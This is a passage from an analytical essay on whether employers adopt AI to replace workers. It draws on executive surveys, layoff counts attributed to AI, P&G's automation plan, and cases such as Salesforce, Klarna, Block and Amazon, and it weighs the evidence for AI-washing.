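This complicates efforts to protect workers by strengthening their bargaining position, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* recommends. A union that wins higher pay also gives firms more reason to replace its members. The outcome can be different if the union bargains over the number of jobs as well as pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that their result doesn't apply when a firm and its workers reach an efficient agreement on both.

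### Weakening labour's hand

A firm could also buy AI to strengthen its bargaining position against the workers it keeps. Suppose an employer has ten workers who each cost $80,000 a year, and it would lose $10,000 a year by replacing one of them with AI. If the other nine then accepted raises 2 percentage points smaller than they would otherwise have demanded, the employer would save $14,400 a year. The purchase would be profitable only because it weakened the workers' bargaining position. But fear of being replaced could make those nine less productive, which could cancel the gain.

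Motives like this are hard to observe, and the best evidence from the history of machine tools is what engineers and managers said. Li, Huang and Shi (2025), in *Forced to Change?*, looked for evidence of them in company data. They studied how US public firms' investment in AI changed between 2010 and 2018 after the media reported labour problems at a firm, such as discrimination or unpaid overtime. They measured this investment by the number of job advertisements that asked for AI skills. They compared each firm with itself over time and controlled for changes that affected its whole industry in a given year.

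AI investment did not change in the year of the reports, but it was 15.3% higher a year later and 17.6% higher the year after that, according to Li, Huang and Shi's *Supplementary Online Appendices for Forced to Change?*. Firms did not increase their investment in other information technology or overall. Those that invested in AI later used less labour, and the investment seemed to be aimed mainly at highly skilled work. Li, Huang and Shi infer that the firms wanted to automate jobs rather than help the people doing them.

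The result is weaker in some checks. Firms with reported problems were much larger than the comparison firms. When Li, Huang and Shi reweighted the comparison firms to match those with reported problems on size and other characteristics, the estimate stayed positive but was significant only at the 10% level. Job advertisements show that a firm wanted AI specialists, but not what it asked them to build.

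Shi argues in the University of Miami's *Labor feeling the squeeze from AI's advance* (2025) that fixing labour problems can be expensive, so in the long run firms try to replace the workers instead. This explanation is mainly about cost. If a firm has to start paying for overtime and an $80,000 job becomes an $88,000 job, the payback period in the earlier example falls from about 1.5 years to 1.3. The firm would then have a stronger reason to buy AI, even if it had no interest in weakening workers' bargaining power.

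A labour shortage could produce the same pattern without any media influence. A firm that can't fill its vacancies may overwork its staff, which leads to complaints and then to news reports, and it may turn to AI for the same reason. The controls in the appendices include size, profitability, labour intensity and collective bargaining, but not wages or unfilled posts. Li, Huang and Shi compare firms within the same industry and year, which rules out shortages that affect a whole industry equally, but not one that affects a single firm or city. The lack of any increase in other technology counts somewhat against this explanation, since a firm short of staff might be expected to buy ordinary labour-saving software too.

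Li, Huang and Shi also suggest that some managers may simply prefer AI to people, which might lead them both to treat their staff badly and to invest in AI. They tried to correct for this statistically and again found a positive effect, significant at the 10% level. If this explanation were right, the media reports would not have prompted the investment, but the replacement would be just as deliberate.

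Of the control variables, collective bargaining is the most relevant to the idea that firms use AI to weaken labour, and it had no detectable relationship with AI investment. This is limited evidence, because the comparison relies on changes within each firm, and few firms gain or lose a union in eight years. A union can also give managers a reason to automate while making automation harder, and the two effects could cancel out. Data on each firm's wages and vacancies would be more useful. If firms that could recruit easily and whose labour costs had not risen still turned to AI after a dispute, neither a labour shortage nor rising labour costs would explain the investment.

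## What executives say they want from AI

Li, Huang and Shi had to use job advertisements and news reports to infer why firms invested in AI. Researchers can also ask executives, who know why their own firms bought it. But executives may not want to admit to every reason, and their answers depend on how researchers word the question.

### The motives of finance chiefs

The most detailed figures come from the CFO (chief financial officer) Survey, which Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta run. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers that 734 finance executives at US companies gave between November 2025 and January 2026. The median company had 118 employees, and just over a fifth had at least 500, the study's threshold for a large firm.

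Executives whose firms had spent money on AI rated nine possible motives on a scale from 0 (not at all important) to 4 (extremely important), where 2 meant "moderately important" and 3 meant "very important". Baslandze and colleagues' *Internet Appendix to "Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce"* reports the averages.

| Motive for investing in AI | Large firms | Small firms | All |
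|---|---|---|---|
| Improving production efficiency | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Improving labour productivity | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Better decisions and management | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Reaching or serving customers | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| New or better products | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Cutting labour costs | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Developing workforce skills | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Cutting other costs | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
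| Upgrading equipment or digital systems | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Baslandze and colleagues conclude that firms currently invest in AI more to improve productivity than to reduce their workforce or costs. The ranking supports that, but firms still rated cutting labour costs moderately important on average, with a score of 2.0. The average also doesn't show how many firms had cutting labour costs as a main motive. Every firm could have answered "moderately", or half could have answered "extremely" and the other half "not at all". In the second case, the firms that answered "extremely" would be good candidates for having a deliberate strategy of replacing workers.

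A bigger problem is that the questions don't distinguish cutting staff from getting more output from the same staff. The questionnaire's examples of production efficiency include "automating or optimizing internal processes", and it defines improving labour productivity as raising revenue or output per worker. The invented insurer that bought a claims system to save 60 salaries could truthfully rate both goals as extremely important, and so could the translation agency that wanted to sell more pages with the same staff.

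Baslandze and colleagues compared executives' motives for using AI with the effect they expected it to have on jobs at 380 firms, holding the other motives and the broad sector constant. Firms that rated cutting labour costs as very or extremely important expected AI's effect on their employment in 2026 to be 1.0 percentage point lower than other firms did. The difference was 0.6 points for firms that gave production efficiency the same rating. Job expectations did not clearly differ for firms that stressed better products or for those that stressed customers.

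So some of the executives who chose "production efficiency" were thinking of a smaller workforce. They also expected routine clerical workers to make up a smaller share of their staff in 2026, by 1.5 percentage points relative to other firms. The comparison left out the labour-productivity motive, so it can't show what executives meant by that. It also explains only about 6% of the variation between firms. And it concerns what firms expected; those that wanted to cut labour costs did not report clearly larger job losses from AI in 2025.

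### Roles, jobs and headcount

Baslandze and colleagues also asked executives to describe, in their own words, the roles that AI had replaced or would replace. Half answered that it would replace none, 6% were unsure, and 44% named some. Office and administrative support was the only large group of occupations that executives described as replaced more often than enhanced, by about two to one. They described management jobs as enhanced about seven times as often as replaced, perhaps partly because they were managers themselves.

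Firms that named roles expected AI to reduce their total employment by only 0.55% in 2026, while firms that named none expected it to add 0.22%. An executive who writes "data entry" may mean a task that several employees each spend only part of their week on.

Large firms expected AI to lower their employment by an average of 0.7% in 2026, while small firms expected a slight increase. Weighting the answers to represent the US economy gives about 502,000 fewer jobs, or less than 0.4% of the workforce, with a margin of error from about 262,000 to 741,000. Roughly three-quarters of the loss would be in finance and in high-skill services, a category that includes professional firms, healthcare and information companies.

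These figures are rough because executives chose from ranges, and Baslandze and colleagues counted a fall of "1 to 5%" as 3%. A 0.7% average could come from 23% of large firms expecting a fall in that range and the rest expecting no change. The total is a forecast of AI's effect on the number of employees, so it can include people whom firms never hire as well as people they lay off. It leaves out new companies, which may create jobs. Baslandze and colleagues also caution that executives find it hard to forecast more than a year ahead, even in normal times.

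The expected losses come mostly from the firms where cutting labour costs scored higher. When every firm counts equally, firms that wanted to cut labour costs did not expect clearly larger productivity gains from AI than others, but when firms with more employees count for more, they expected an extra 2.2 percentage points of productivity growth in 2026. Wanting better products was associated with somewhat larger gains on the same measure, so even among big employers, cutting labour costs was one of several routes to higher productivity.

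### A median budget of $300,000

An investment strategy requires firms to commit substantial money. The median large firm expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, less than the cost of four $80,000 jobs. The median small firm expected to spend $12,500, enough to pay for one such job for about two months.

The median AI budget per employee was $258 at large firms and $357 at small ones. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, spending per developer on the main coding tool was about 40 times the large-firm median. Subscriptions, services and training made up 54% of the planned AI budget at large firms and 65% at small ones, while hardware made up only 13% and 7%. About two-thirds of large firms expected to spend less than one cent on AI for every dollar of capital expenditure.

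At a typical firm, then, "investment" mostly means renting software and teaching people to use it. This commits the firm to much less than building a plant does, because the firm can cancel a subscription that disappoints. But typical firms account for little of the total spending. Planned spending averaged $8.3 million across all firms, while the median was $35,000, because a few very large budgets pull up the average. Among large firms, 31% expected to spend more than $1 million. If any firms are deliberately using AI to replace workers, they are more likely to be these large spenders than typical firms.

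Low spending also doesn't rule out AI replacing as many workers as executives expected. In the earlier payback example, an AI system that did a whole job cost $10,000 a year to use. At that price, $258 per employee would cover the yearly fees for replacing about 2.6% of the workforce, well above the 0.7% fall that large firms expected. Integration costs would use up much of the difference.

### What executives in four countries expect

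The NBER survey, in which about nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected employment so far, included no questions about motives. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Central banks in the US, the UK and Germany and a university in Australia put the same questions to senior managers between November 2025 and January 2026. The average effects on employment over the past three years were tiny, ranging from a fall of 0.14% in the UK to a rise of 0.32% in Australia.

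Executives expected larger effects over the next three years. While 63% still predicted no effect on employment, 26% predicted a fall, including 8% who thought it would exceed 5%. The average forecast was a fall of 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries by 2028. British executives expected a fall of 1.4% and American executives a fall of 1.2%. The German and Australian forecasts were smaller, which Yotzov and colleagues suggest may be due to stricter labour regulation.

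The same executives forecast AI's effect on productivity, which the survey defined as sales volume per employee. Combining the two forecasts shows roughly how much of the gain would come from higher sales and how much from fewer employees.

| Expected effect of AI over three years | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Sales per employee | +2.3% | +1.9% |
| Number of employees | −1.2% | −1.4% |
| Sales (implied) | +1.1% | +0.5% |
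| Share of productivity gain from fewer employees | About half | About three-quarters |

When British executives say that AI will make their firms more productive, they are, on average, mostly forecasting that fewer people will make slightly more sales. In early 2025, British firms expected a productivity gain of 1.5% and an employment fall of 0.8%, so fewer employees accounted for only about half of the gain. Over the following year, their forecast of job losses grew faster than their forecast of productivity. These shares are approximate because executives answered in broad bands. The forecasts also don't establish motive, since an executive can expect a smaller workforce without having bought AI to get one.

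The finding that about two-thirds of the fall would come from reduced hiring is based on only part of the UK sample, and only on firms there that expected AI to reduce their employment. It provides no direct evidence about the other three countries.

Executives also disagree about which industries will lose jobs. UK executives expected the largest falls in wholesale and retail (2%) and in hotels and restaurants (1.8%), whereas American finance chiefs in the CFO Survey pointed to finance and high-skill services. This may be because the surveys cover different countries and periods, but executives may also not yet know where the losses will fall.

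### What employees expect

Yotzov and colleagues asked about 3,000 people in the US the same questions in December 2025. On average, employees expected AI to raise employment at their own firm by 0.5% over three years, while American executives expected AI to reduce it by 1.2%. Employees also expected a smaller productivity gain than executives did (0.9% versus 2.3%).

The gap could exist because executives have plans they haven't shared with their staff. Employees may also be judging from their own work, where AI has so far helped them, without seeing next year's hiring budget. Or they may be optimistic because the alternative is unpleasant to think about. The survey can't separate these explanations, but it suggests that executives were not just repeating a view shared throughout their firms.

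### How much the surveys could be hiding

Executives have fairly little reason to give misleading answers in these surveys, though they may still play down replacing workers because it is an unpopular reason to buy AI. Finance chiefs have nothing obvious to gain by misleading the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond about their software budgets, and the CFO Survey publishes its data without names. Most respondents across the surveys belong to long-running panels, and the US and UK panels are unpaid.

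Some executives may understate their interest in cutting labour costs out of habit or embarrassment. In the CFO Survey, labour costs scored 0.7 points below labour productivity. For the two to be level, as many as 70% of firms would have had to rate cutting labour costs one step too low. At large firms the gap was just under 0.5 points, so about half of them would have had to do so. Even honest answers could make the ranking misleading, because an executive who wants the same output from fewer people can call that labour productivity.

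Executives also seem to overrate what AI has done for them. Those in the CFO Survey reported that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but their answers about revenue and employment implied a gain of only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think the benefits have not reached revenue yet. The gap could also mean that executives are too optimistic, in which case some firms will have planned job cuts around savings they never get.

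Firms in the panels forecast ordinary business outcomes reasonably well. Yotzov and colleagues compared firms' predictions of their own sales and employment with the results a year later and found that the two moved together. In one panel, though, a firm that expected its employment to grow 10 percentage points faster than another's saw it grow only about 5 points faster. Executives have also had much more practice forecasting next year's sales than forecasting what AI will do to their staff.

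Both surveys ended in January 2026, so they don't reflect what executives have learned since. These expectations can change quickly, as they did in the UK during 2025.

### Procter & Gamble's target for 2030

A few firms can also have far larger plans than a survey average suggests. On 19 November 2026, the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G) told investors that it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030, including contractors, as it automated more of its supply chain. The company expects to save $1.8 billion a year, partly from the smaller workforce, according to Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026).

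P&G did not say how many people this meant. It had earlier said that the affected areas employed 52,000 people in 35 countries, according to trend.at's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026). That implies 10,400 to 15,600 jobs, excluding contractors. Sellers (2026), in *P&G's automation push puts up to 30% of supply jobs at risk*, reaches almost the same range from the manufacturing headcount in the annual report.

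If each of those jobs cost $80,000 a year, cutting them would save between $0.8 billion and $1.25 billion, or roughly half to two-thirds of the $1.8 billion. Many of P&G's workers live in lower-wage countries, though, and at $40,000 a job the share would be between a quarter and a third. On either assumption, labour savings are a substantial part of the return. P&G also set the headcount target years in advance, which puts its statements among the closest public examples of a business case that includes job cuts.

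P&G's executives describe the purpose differently. Andre Schulten, the chief financial officer, said the main aim of the savings was reinvestment, so that P&G could grow faster than its market. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain how the company will save the money.

Rising costs could also explain part of the plan. P&G expects higher commodity prices to cost it about $1.4 billion after tax in its 2027 financial year, and Sellers concludes that automation and cost pressure both appear to be reasons for the plan. Brian Jacobsen, a strategist at Annex Wealth Management, questioned how much of P&G's wider $10 billion savings plan would be new efficiency and how much would only offset higher energy and freight costs. Falling demand is a less likely explanation, since sales grew by 4% in the latest quarter, excluding acquisitions and currency effects, according to trend.at.

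The role of AI is also unclear. P&G has worked on its supply-chain programme, Supply 3.0, for several years, and automating a factory or warehouse can mean using robots, sensors and scheduling software of kinds that existed long before chatbots. The company has not said which plants or types of job it will cut, or how much of the work AI will take over. The plan is therefore good evidence that a large employer is automating partly to employ fewer people, but weaker evidence that AI made this worthwhile.

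The target doesn't necessarily mean mass layoffs either. If 5% to 9% of product-supply workers left each year and P&G replaced none of them, it would reach its target by attrition alone, as the invented insurer planned to.

P&G also shows how the word "productivity" can cover a plan to employ fewer people. P&G (2025) presented its plan to cut up to 7,000 non-manufacturing jobs, about 15% of the total, as a way to fuel growth through productivity. It spoke of "making roles broader, teams smaller", with the help of automation. *Productivity to Fuel Growth and Value Creation*, part of P&G's 2025 annual report, describes productivity as a way to fund investment and offset rising costs, and the supply chain as one of its biggest sources. The company uses "productivity" to mean savings. A finance chief who used the word that way could give productivity the highest rating in the CFO Survey while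 planning to cut a quarter of the workforce.

Statements to investors have the opposite bias from surveys. Shareholders like to hear about lower costs, so a company has reason to choose an impressive target and credit modern technology for it. Jacobsen said he wanted to see results before accepting P&G's promise. But a numerical target with a date is harder to abandon than a remark about AI's potential, and by 2030 anyone will be able to compare P&G's headcount and output with its promise.

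### Hiring rules and internal plans

Some companies have written a preference for AI into their hiring process. In April 2025, Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told employees in a memo that teams asking for more staff must first show why AI could not do the work. This reverses the usual practice, in which managers have to justify buying a new system.

Such a rule is direct evidence on one test of intent, whether the firm considered alternatives that use people, because it requires managers to try AI first. It is weaker evidence that AI replaces anyone. Managers may easily show that AI can't do the job, and readers can't tell from a memo how many hiring requests the company turned down or whether it would have approved them before. A company could also adopt the rule to hold down hiring for ordinary budget reasons, because it sounds more forward-looking than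 a hiring freeze.

Internal company documents avoid some of the problems of surveys and investor presentations. In October 2025, The New York Times reported on internal plans at Amazon, where the robotics team expected automation to let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the US by 2027. This would save about 30 cents on each item that Amazon picked, packed and delivered. By 2033, when executives expected to sell twice as many products, automation could replace the need for more than 600,000 hires.

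Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. This caution is reasonable, because a robotics team has its own reasons to promise large savings and a board may not accept its figures. The plans also concern warehouse robots more than chatbots or coding agents. But they quantify the planned labour savings, in people and in cents per item, and were not written to please the public. They include avoided hires, which a survey question about falling employment could easily miss.

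## Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Since 2023, companies announcing layoffs have increasingly given AI as the reason. Most news stories about the trend rely on a single count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new jobs.

### How Challenger counts

Each month, Challenger, Gray & Christmas adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. Its *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) divides the 1,206,374 cuts announced in 2025 into 28 categories. The categories add up to that total, so each cut is counted under only one reason, even if the employer had several. The AI category contains 54,836 cuts, or 4.5% of the total.

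The boundaries of the AI category are unclear. Another 20,219 cuts came under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", and the economics blog Econbrowser (2026) calculated that adding these would raise the share to 6.2%. AI may also have played a part in some of the 215,003 cuts attributed to "restructuring" and "cost-cutting". However, the early AI figures included some cuts that were not labour replacement. Fortune (2024) reported that they combined cuts where the technology had replaced tasks with cuts that freed up money to hire AI specialists.

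Announced cuts also differ from actual job losses. The exchange operator CME Group notes that the total can include closed vacancies and withdrawn hiring plans, and that some cuts never happen. It adds that the count doesn't separate layoffs from attrition and leaves out jobs that disappear in small batches. The figures can therefore include an employer that publishes a plan to shrink by attrition but omit the retailer that quietly leaves 12 support jobs empty.

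The figures for November 2026 show how much one company's plan can affect the monthly count of job cuts attributed to AI. Challenger recorded 20,992 such cuts that month, up from 1,265 in October, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Procter & Gamble announced its plan for 2030 the same month. The plan implies 10,400 to 15,600 fewer jobs, and the company named AI among its reasons. Challenger's own release (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*) puts that month's cuts at 16,807 in consumer products and 15,790 in Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters. Ohio had 1,380 cuts a year earlier.

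P&G therefore probably accounts for most of both totals. If Challenger attributed the whole plan to AI, the plan makes up between half and three-quarters of November's AI cuts. P&G has not yet cut most of those jobs, and many may be outside the US.

### From 5% to 21% of announced cuts

Employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI between January and November 2026, compared with 54,694 in the same months of 2025. The share of cuts attributed to AI rose even faster than the number because employers announced far fewer cuts overall. Most of that drop came from the federal government, which had cut hundreds of thousands of jobs in early 2025 through the Department of Government Efficiency. This table separates government from other employers and is based on the assumption that no government cuts were attributed to AI.

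| | January–November 2025 | January–November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |
| Government | 308,091 | 23,794 | −92% |
| Other employers | 862,730 | 668,716 | −22% |
| Attributed to AI | 54,694 | 142,393 | +160% |
| AI as a share of all cuts | 4.7% | 20.6% | |
| AI as a share outside government | 6.3% | 21.3% | |

So the end of the government cuts explains little of the increase in AI's share. But total layoffs outside government fell by 22%, whereas one might expect them to rise if AI had caused 88,000 layoffs on top of the usual ones. Some employers may now say "AI" where they would once have said "restructuring". The totals can't prove this, because ordinary layoffs could also have fallen for unrelated reasons.

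The monthly figures are too erratic to track how much work AI is taking over. AI's share of announced cuts was 7% in January 2026 and 40% in May, when employers attributed a record 38,579 cuts to AI, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026). By October the share was 3%. May and November together accounted for 42% of the year's AI cuts. The 2025 cuts were just as uneven, with 31,039 of the 54,836 coming in October, the month Amazon announced 14,000 corporate cuts. These swings reflect when a few large employers made announcements, since AI systems did not become much worse at office work between May and October 2026.

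Employers' willingness to mention AI has also changed. In early 2024, Andrew Challenger told Fortune that his firm was "certainly undercounting" AI cuts, because any company that mentioned AI got weeks of unwelcome headlines. Two years later, executives were announcing such cuts themselves. In August 2026, Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026) reported that communications specialists were advising against turning layoffs into "an AI victory lap", which could put off employees and recruits. The AI count stayed low for the next two months, perhaps partly because of that advice.

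Even the 2026 figure is small compared with ordinary job loss. Between 1.5 million and 1.8 million US workers lose their jobs in a typical month, according to research described in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At that rate, the cuts attributed to AI in 2026 would be about 0.8% of all job losses. However, most job losses are never announced, including any that AI causes at small firms.

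### Salesforce and Klarna

Counting the reasons employers give for layoffs can't show which reasons are true, but there is more evidence about individual companies. The best evidence that AI has actually replaced workers comes from customer service at Salesforce and Klarna, a Swedish payments company.

Salesforce put its AI agent, Agentforce, on its own help site in October 2024. Less than a year later, CEO Marc Benioff said on a podcast that he had cut the support team from 9,000 people to about 5,000 because he needed fewer "heads". He said AI was handling about half of customer conversations. These figures are at least consistent with each other. If the total number of conversations did not grow and those left to people were as hard as before, the workload per person stayed roughly the same, because the team lost about half its work and 44% of its people.

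How the 4,000 people left is less clear. The Irish Times describes the change as "slashing" the positions, whereas Salesforce said it had stopped filling support vacancies and moved hundreds of people into other work, such as sales. If 24% of the team left each year, as at the hypothetical retailer, attrition alone would take more than two years to shrink it from 9,000 to 5,000. At that rate, if the reduction began when the agent went live, Salesforce must also have moved or dismissed many people.

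Over-hiring is another possible explanation. Salesforce grew from about 49,000 employees in early 2020 to almost 80,000 three years later, and when it laid off a tenth of them in January 2023, Benioff admitted that it had hired too many. But over-hiring doesn't explain why Salesforce later cut support so heavily while recruiting salespeople. Replacement by AI fits that pattern better, and Benioff's remark about needing fewer heads suggests that he welcomed it. Salesforce also sells Agentforce to other companies, and a 44% cut in its own support team is good advertising for it.

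In February 2024, Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, the work of 700 full-time agents. It said the average time to resolve a query had fallen from 11 minutes to less than two, and it expected the assistant to add $40 million to that year's profit. Klarna had stopped most hiring a few months earlier. Its own workforce shrank from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, mostly through attrition, while its revenue grew. Many of its customer service agents worked for outside contractors, so these headcount figures do not show how many agents lost work.

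In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company would recruit human agents again so that customers could always reach a person. He said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how Klarna organised the work, and that this had lowered quality. The new agents were a small pilot group who worked remotely with flexible hours. Klarna kept its AI assistant, although newspapers called the decision to hire a reversal. Later in 2025, the company credited the assistant with the work of 853 agents.

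Siemiatkowski's admission is unusually good evidence of motive, because it was embarrassing and he had no obvious reason to invent it. A company that judges a project mainly by cost, and whose main cost is people, is counting on saving labour. The partial return to human agents is also evidence that AI was not just a pretext for the layoffs, since a company that had only pretended to use AI would have had no reason to complain about the quality of the AI's work.

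Part of the fall in Klarna's headcount has other explanations. The company had laid off about a tenth of its staff in 2022, when investors cut its valuation by 85%, and it was preparing to go public while Siemiatkowski was making his boldest claims about AI. Klarna therefore had reasons to shrink that were unrelated to AI, and a reason to present the cuts as a technological success. These motives cast more doubt on how much of the reduction was due to AI than on whether AI replaced any workers.

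### Block and Amazon

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, cut about 4,000 of its more than 10,000 jobs in February 2026. Its co-founder Jack Dorsey said "a significantly smaller team, using the tools we're building" could do more and do it better. He also said the business was strong, and its gross profit was growing, so weak demand is an unlikely explanation for the cuts.

Block had released its own coding agent, Goose, a year earlier, and its engineers used it widely. But after losing 40% of staff, each remaining employee has to produce 67% more to keep output the same. AI raised code changes by an estimated 46% at the company that He and colleagues studied, and Block would have needed a larger gain than that across its lawyers, marketers and managers as well as its programmers.

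Block could manage with a smaller productivity gain if some of the work was unnecessary. It had grown from fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 to about 13,000 four years later. After the layoffs, Dorsey acknowledged on social media that the company had over-hired during the pandemic by building separate organisations for Square and Cash App, but said it had corrected this in 2024. Merging duplicate teams reduces the number of employees needed, with or without AI. Even after the cut, Block has about 50% more employees than it had in 2019.

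The most likely explanation is that the layoffs had several causes, and that AI made Dorsey confident enough to cut far more jobs at once than he otherwise would have. Block's later output and hiring will be better evidence than his explanation. If the company keeps launching products with a staff of about 6,000, the case that AI replaced the workers will be stronger. If it advertises the same jobs again, that would suggest that Dorsey was sincere but wrong about the tools, or that AI was never the main reason.

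Amazon's account of its cuts has changed several times. In June 2025, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that generative AI and agents would probably reduce its corporate workforce over the next few years. He told employees that Amazon would "need fewer people doing some of the jobs" they did, according to Gizmodo. Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs that October, but Jassy then told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", and attributed them to culture. Amazon cut another 16,000 jobs in January 2026, bringing the total to nearly a tenth of its corporate staff. It has since said that most of the cuts were meant to reduce bureaucracy, according to *Did AI take your job, or was your employer ‘AI-Washing’?* (2026), a New York Times article republished by Oman Observer.

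Amazon also hired heavily during the pandemic and had already cut 27,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023. Neither its plan to remove layers of managers nor GitLab's similar one requires AI to do the managers' work. The New York Times reported that most analysts thought Amazon wanted the savings for data centres.

Amazon is a poor example of AI-washing, though critics often use it as one. It told investors that AI was not the reason for its layoffs, which a company trying to blame AI would be unlikely to do. Jassy may have been playing down a connection that had become unpopular, or he may have been telling the truth about the October layoffs while still expecting AI to take over jobs later. Either way, his June message is evidence of what Amazon expects from AI, while the 30,000 cuts are weak evidence that AI has replaced anyone there.

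### The case for AI-washing

The best-known case that employers are exaggerating AI's part in layoffs comes from a January 2026 briefing by the forecasting firm Oxford Economics. As Lichtenberg reports, Oxford Economics argued that blaming AI "conveys a more positive message to investors" than admitting to weak demand or past over-hiring, and suspected some companies of presenting bad news as good news in this way. It also pointed out that employers blamed market and economic conditions for 245,000 cuts in the first 11 months of 2025, more than four times as many as they blamed on AI.

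Oxford Economics also proposed a test. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should be growing faster, and in general it wasn't. This is a reasonable argument against large-scale replacement, but it can't show whether particular announcements are honest. Suppose AI took over all 54,836 of the jobs that employers attributed to it in 2025, with no loss of output. In an economy with about 160 million workers, output per worker would rise by 0.03%, far too little to notice in national statistics.

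Comparing companies' layoff announcements with the AI they had provides more direct evidence. Forrester wrote in January 2026 that many companies announcing AI layoffs did not have "mature, vetted" AI applications ready to do the work. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune that the headline of such an announcement often credits AI, but the company says in the text that it expects AI to cover the work. Carl-Benedikt Frey told the Financial Times that he had seen no compelling evidence that these firms were automating a lot of work.

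Some layoffs that employers attribute to AI fall on jobs that AI had little to do with. In January 2026, Meta cut about 1,000 jobs from its virtual-reality division as it moved money towards AI devices. These layoffs should be counted as cuts that fund AI spending, not as automation.

Accusing a company of AI-washing means accusing it of dishonesty, but the critics' evidence mostly concerns whether AI is ready to do the work. An executive who thinks an untested system will soon do the work of 500 people may be foolish without being dishonest. George Denlinger of the staffing agency Robert Half describes a milder form of AI-washing in CPA Practice Advisor's *Companies Are Warming Up to Saying AI is the Reason*, where he says companies blame AI "even though it is not the only reason". Since Challenger gives each cut one reason, a company with three reasons can be counted under AI without having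 said anything false.

### Whether investors reward the explanation

If executives mention AI to impress investors, it seemed to work for Block, whose shares rose by about 22%, according to Ellison. But Block announced the layoffs together with its quarterly results, so the rise can't be credited solely to the layoffs, let alone to the explanation for them.

A Financial Times analysis, reprinted in The Irish Times, looked at a year of job cuts that companies had linked to AI. Fewer than half of the announcements were followed by a higher share price the next day. Over the following 30 trading days, the companies' shares did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies. Ma and his colleagues, and researchers at Goldman Sachs, also found that investors did not generally reward such announcements.

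About half of all shares rise on an ordinary day, so the next-day result is close to what would be expected if the announcements had no effect. The 30-day result looks worse, but many of the companies were software firms, and investors were already selling software shares in 2026 for fear that AI would make the firms' products obsolete. The comparison with the whole Nasdaq may therefore reflect the software industry's troubles rather than the effect of the announcements.

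None of these results shows how the same company's shares would have moved if it had given another reason for the layoffs, which is what matters for AI-washing. A good study would compare layoffs of similar size at similar companies, some blamed on AI and others on weak sales, and leave out those announced on the same day as financial results. Even if share prices fell in both groups, it might well find that they fell less when companies blamed AI. Executives may also act on a mistaken belief about what investors like. Cappelli recalls that share prices once rose on news of layoffs, so companies announced "phantom layoffs" that they never carried out, until investors noticed a few decades ago and the rises stopped.

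### Cutting jobs before the AI is ready

Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives around the world in December 2025 about AI and headcount. They published the results in the *Harvard Business Review* in January 2026 as *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance*. In anticipation of AI, 39% had made small or moderate reductions in headcount and 21% had made large ones. Another 29% were hiring fewer people than normal. Only 2% had made large reductions because of AI already in use.

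These figures are hard to reconcile with the NBER survey, in which few executives said that AI had affected employment so far. The NBER's panels include many small firms that barely use AI, which explains part of the gap. The word "anticipation" may explain more of it, because an executive who cut staff for several reasons and also expects a lot from AI can easily agree afterwards that the cut was made in anticipation of AI. The ten-to-one ratio of large cuts made in anticipation to large cuts based on results is probably more reliable than either percentage, because the same people answered both questions.

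Enrique Lores, then chief executive of HP, told investors in November 2025 that the company saw a "significant opportunity to embed AI", which would lead to as many as 6,000 job cuts over several years. Molly Kinder, who studies AI and work at the Brookings Institution, told The New York Times that such cuts let executives present themselves as at the cutting edge, which is a more attractive message than "the business is ailing".

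An employer that dismisses 500 people because it believes software will do their work is making a deliberate bet on AI, although critics often treat such anticipatory cuts as a kind of AI-washing. Even if the software fails, the employer intended to replace those workers with it, so the attempt is evidence that firms pursue automation as a strategy.

That reply is right about sincere bets, but many of them are oddly timed. Suppose a job costs $80,000 a year, the work is worth $100,000 to the employer, and AI will be able to do it in a year. An employer that cuts the job today loses $20,000 over that year and gains nothing it couldn't have gained by waiting. If the work is worth only $70,000, cutting the job today saves $10,000 over the year, but then the cut makes sense even if the AI never arrives. So an employer that lays people off well before the AI is ready often has another reason,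 such as having hired too many people or wanting to please investors.

This argument has exceptions. Some executives cut staff early to force the remaining managers to adopt AI. One large round of layoffs may damage morale less than several small ones, and employers in some countries have to start consulting on layoffs months in advance. The argument also doesn't apply to plans like P&G's if the company announces the cuts early but makes them only as the new equipment arrives.

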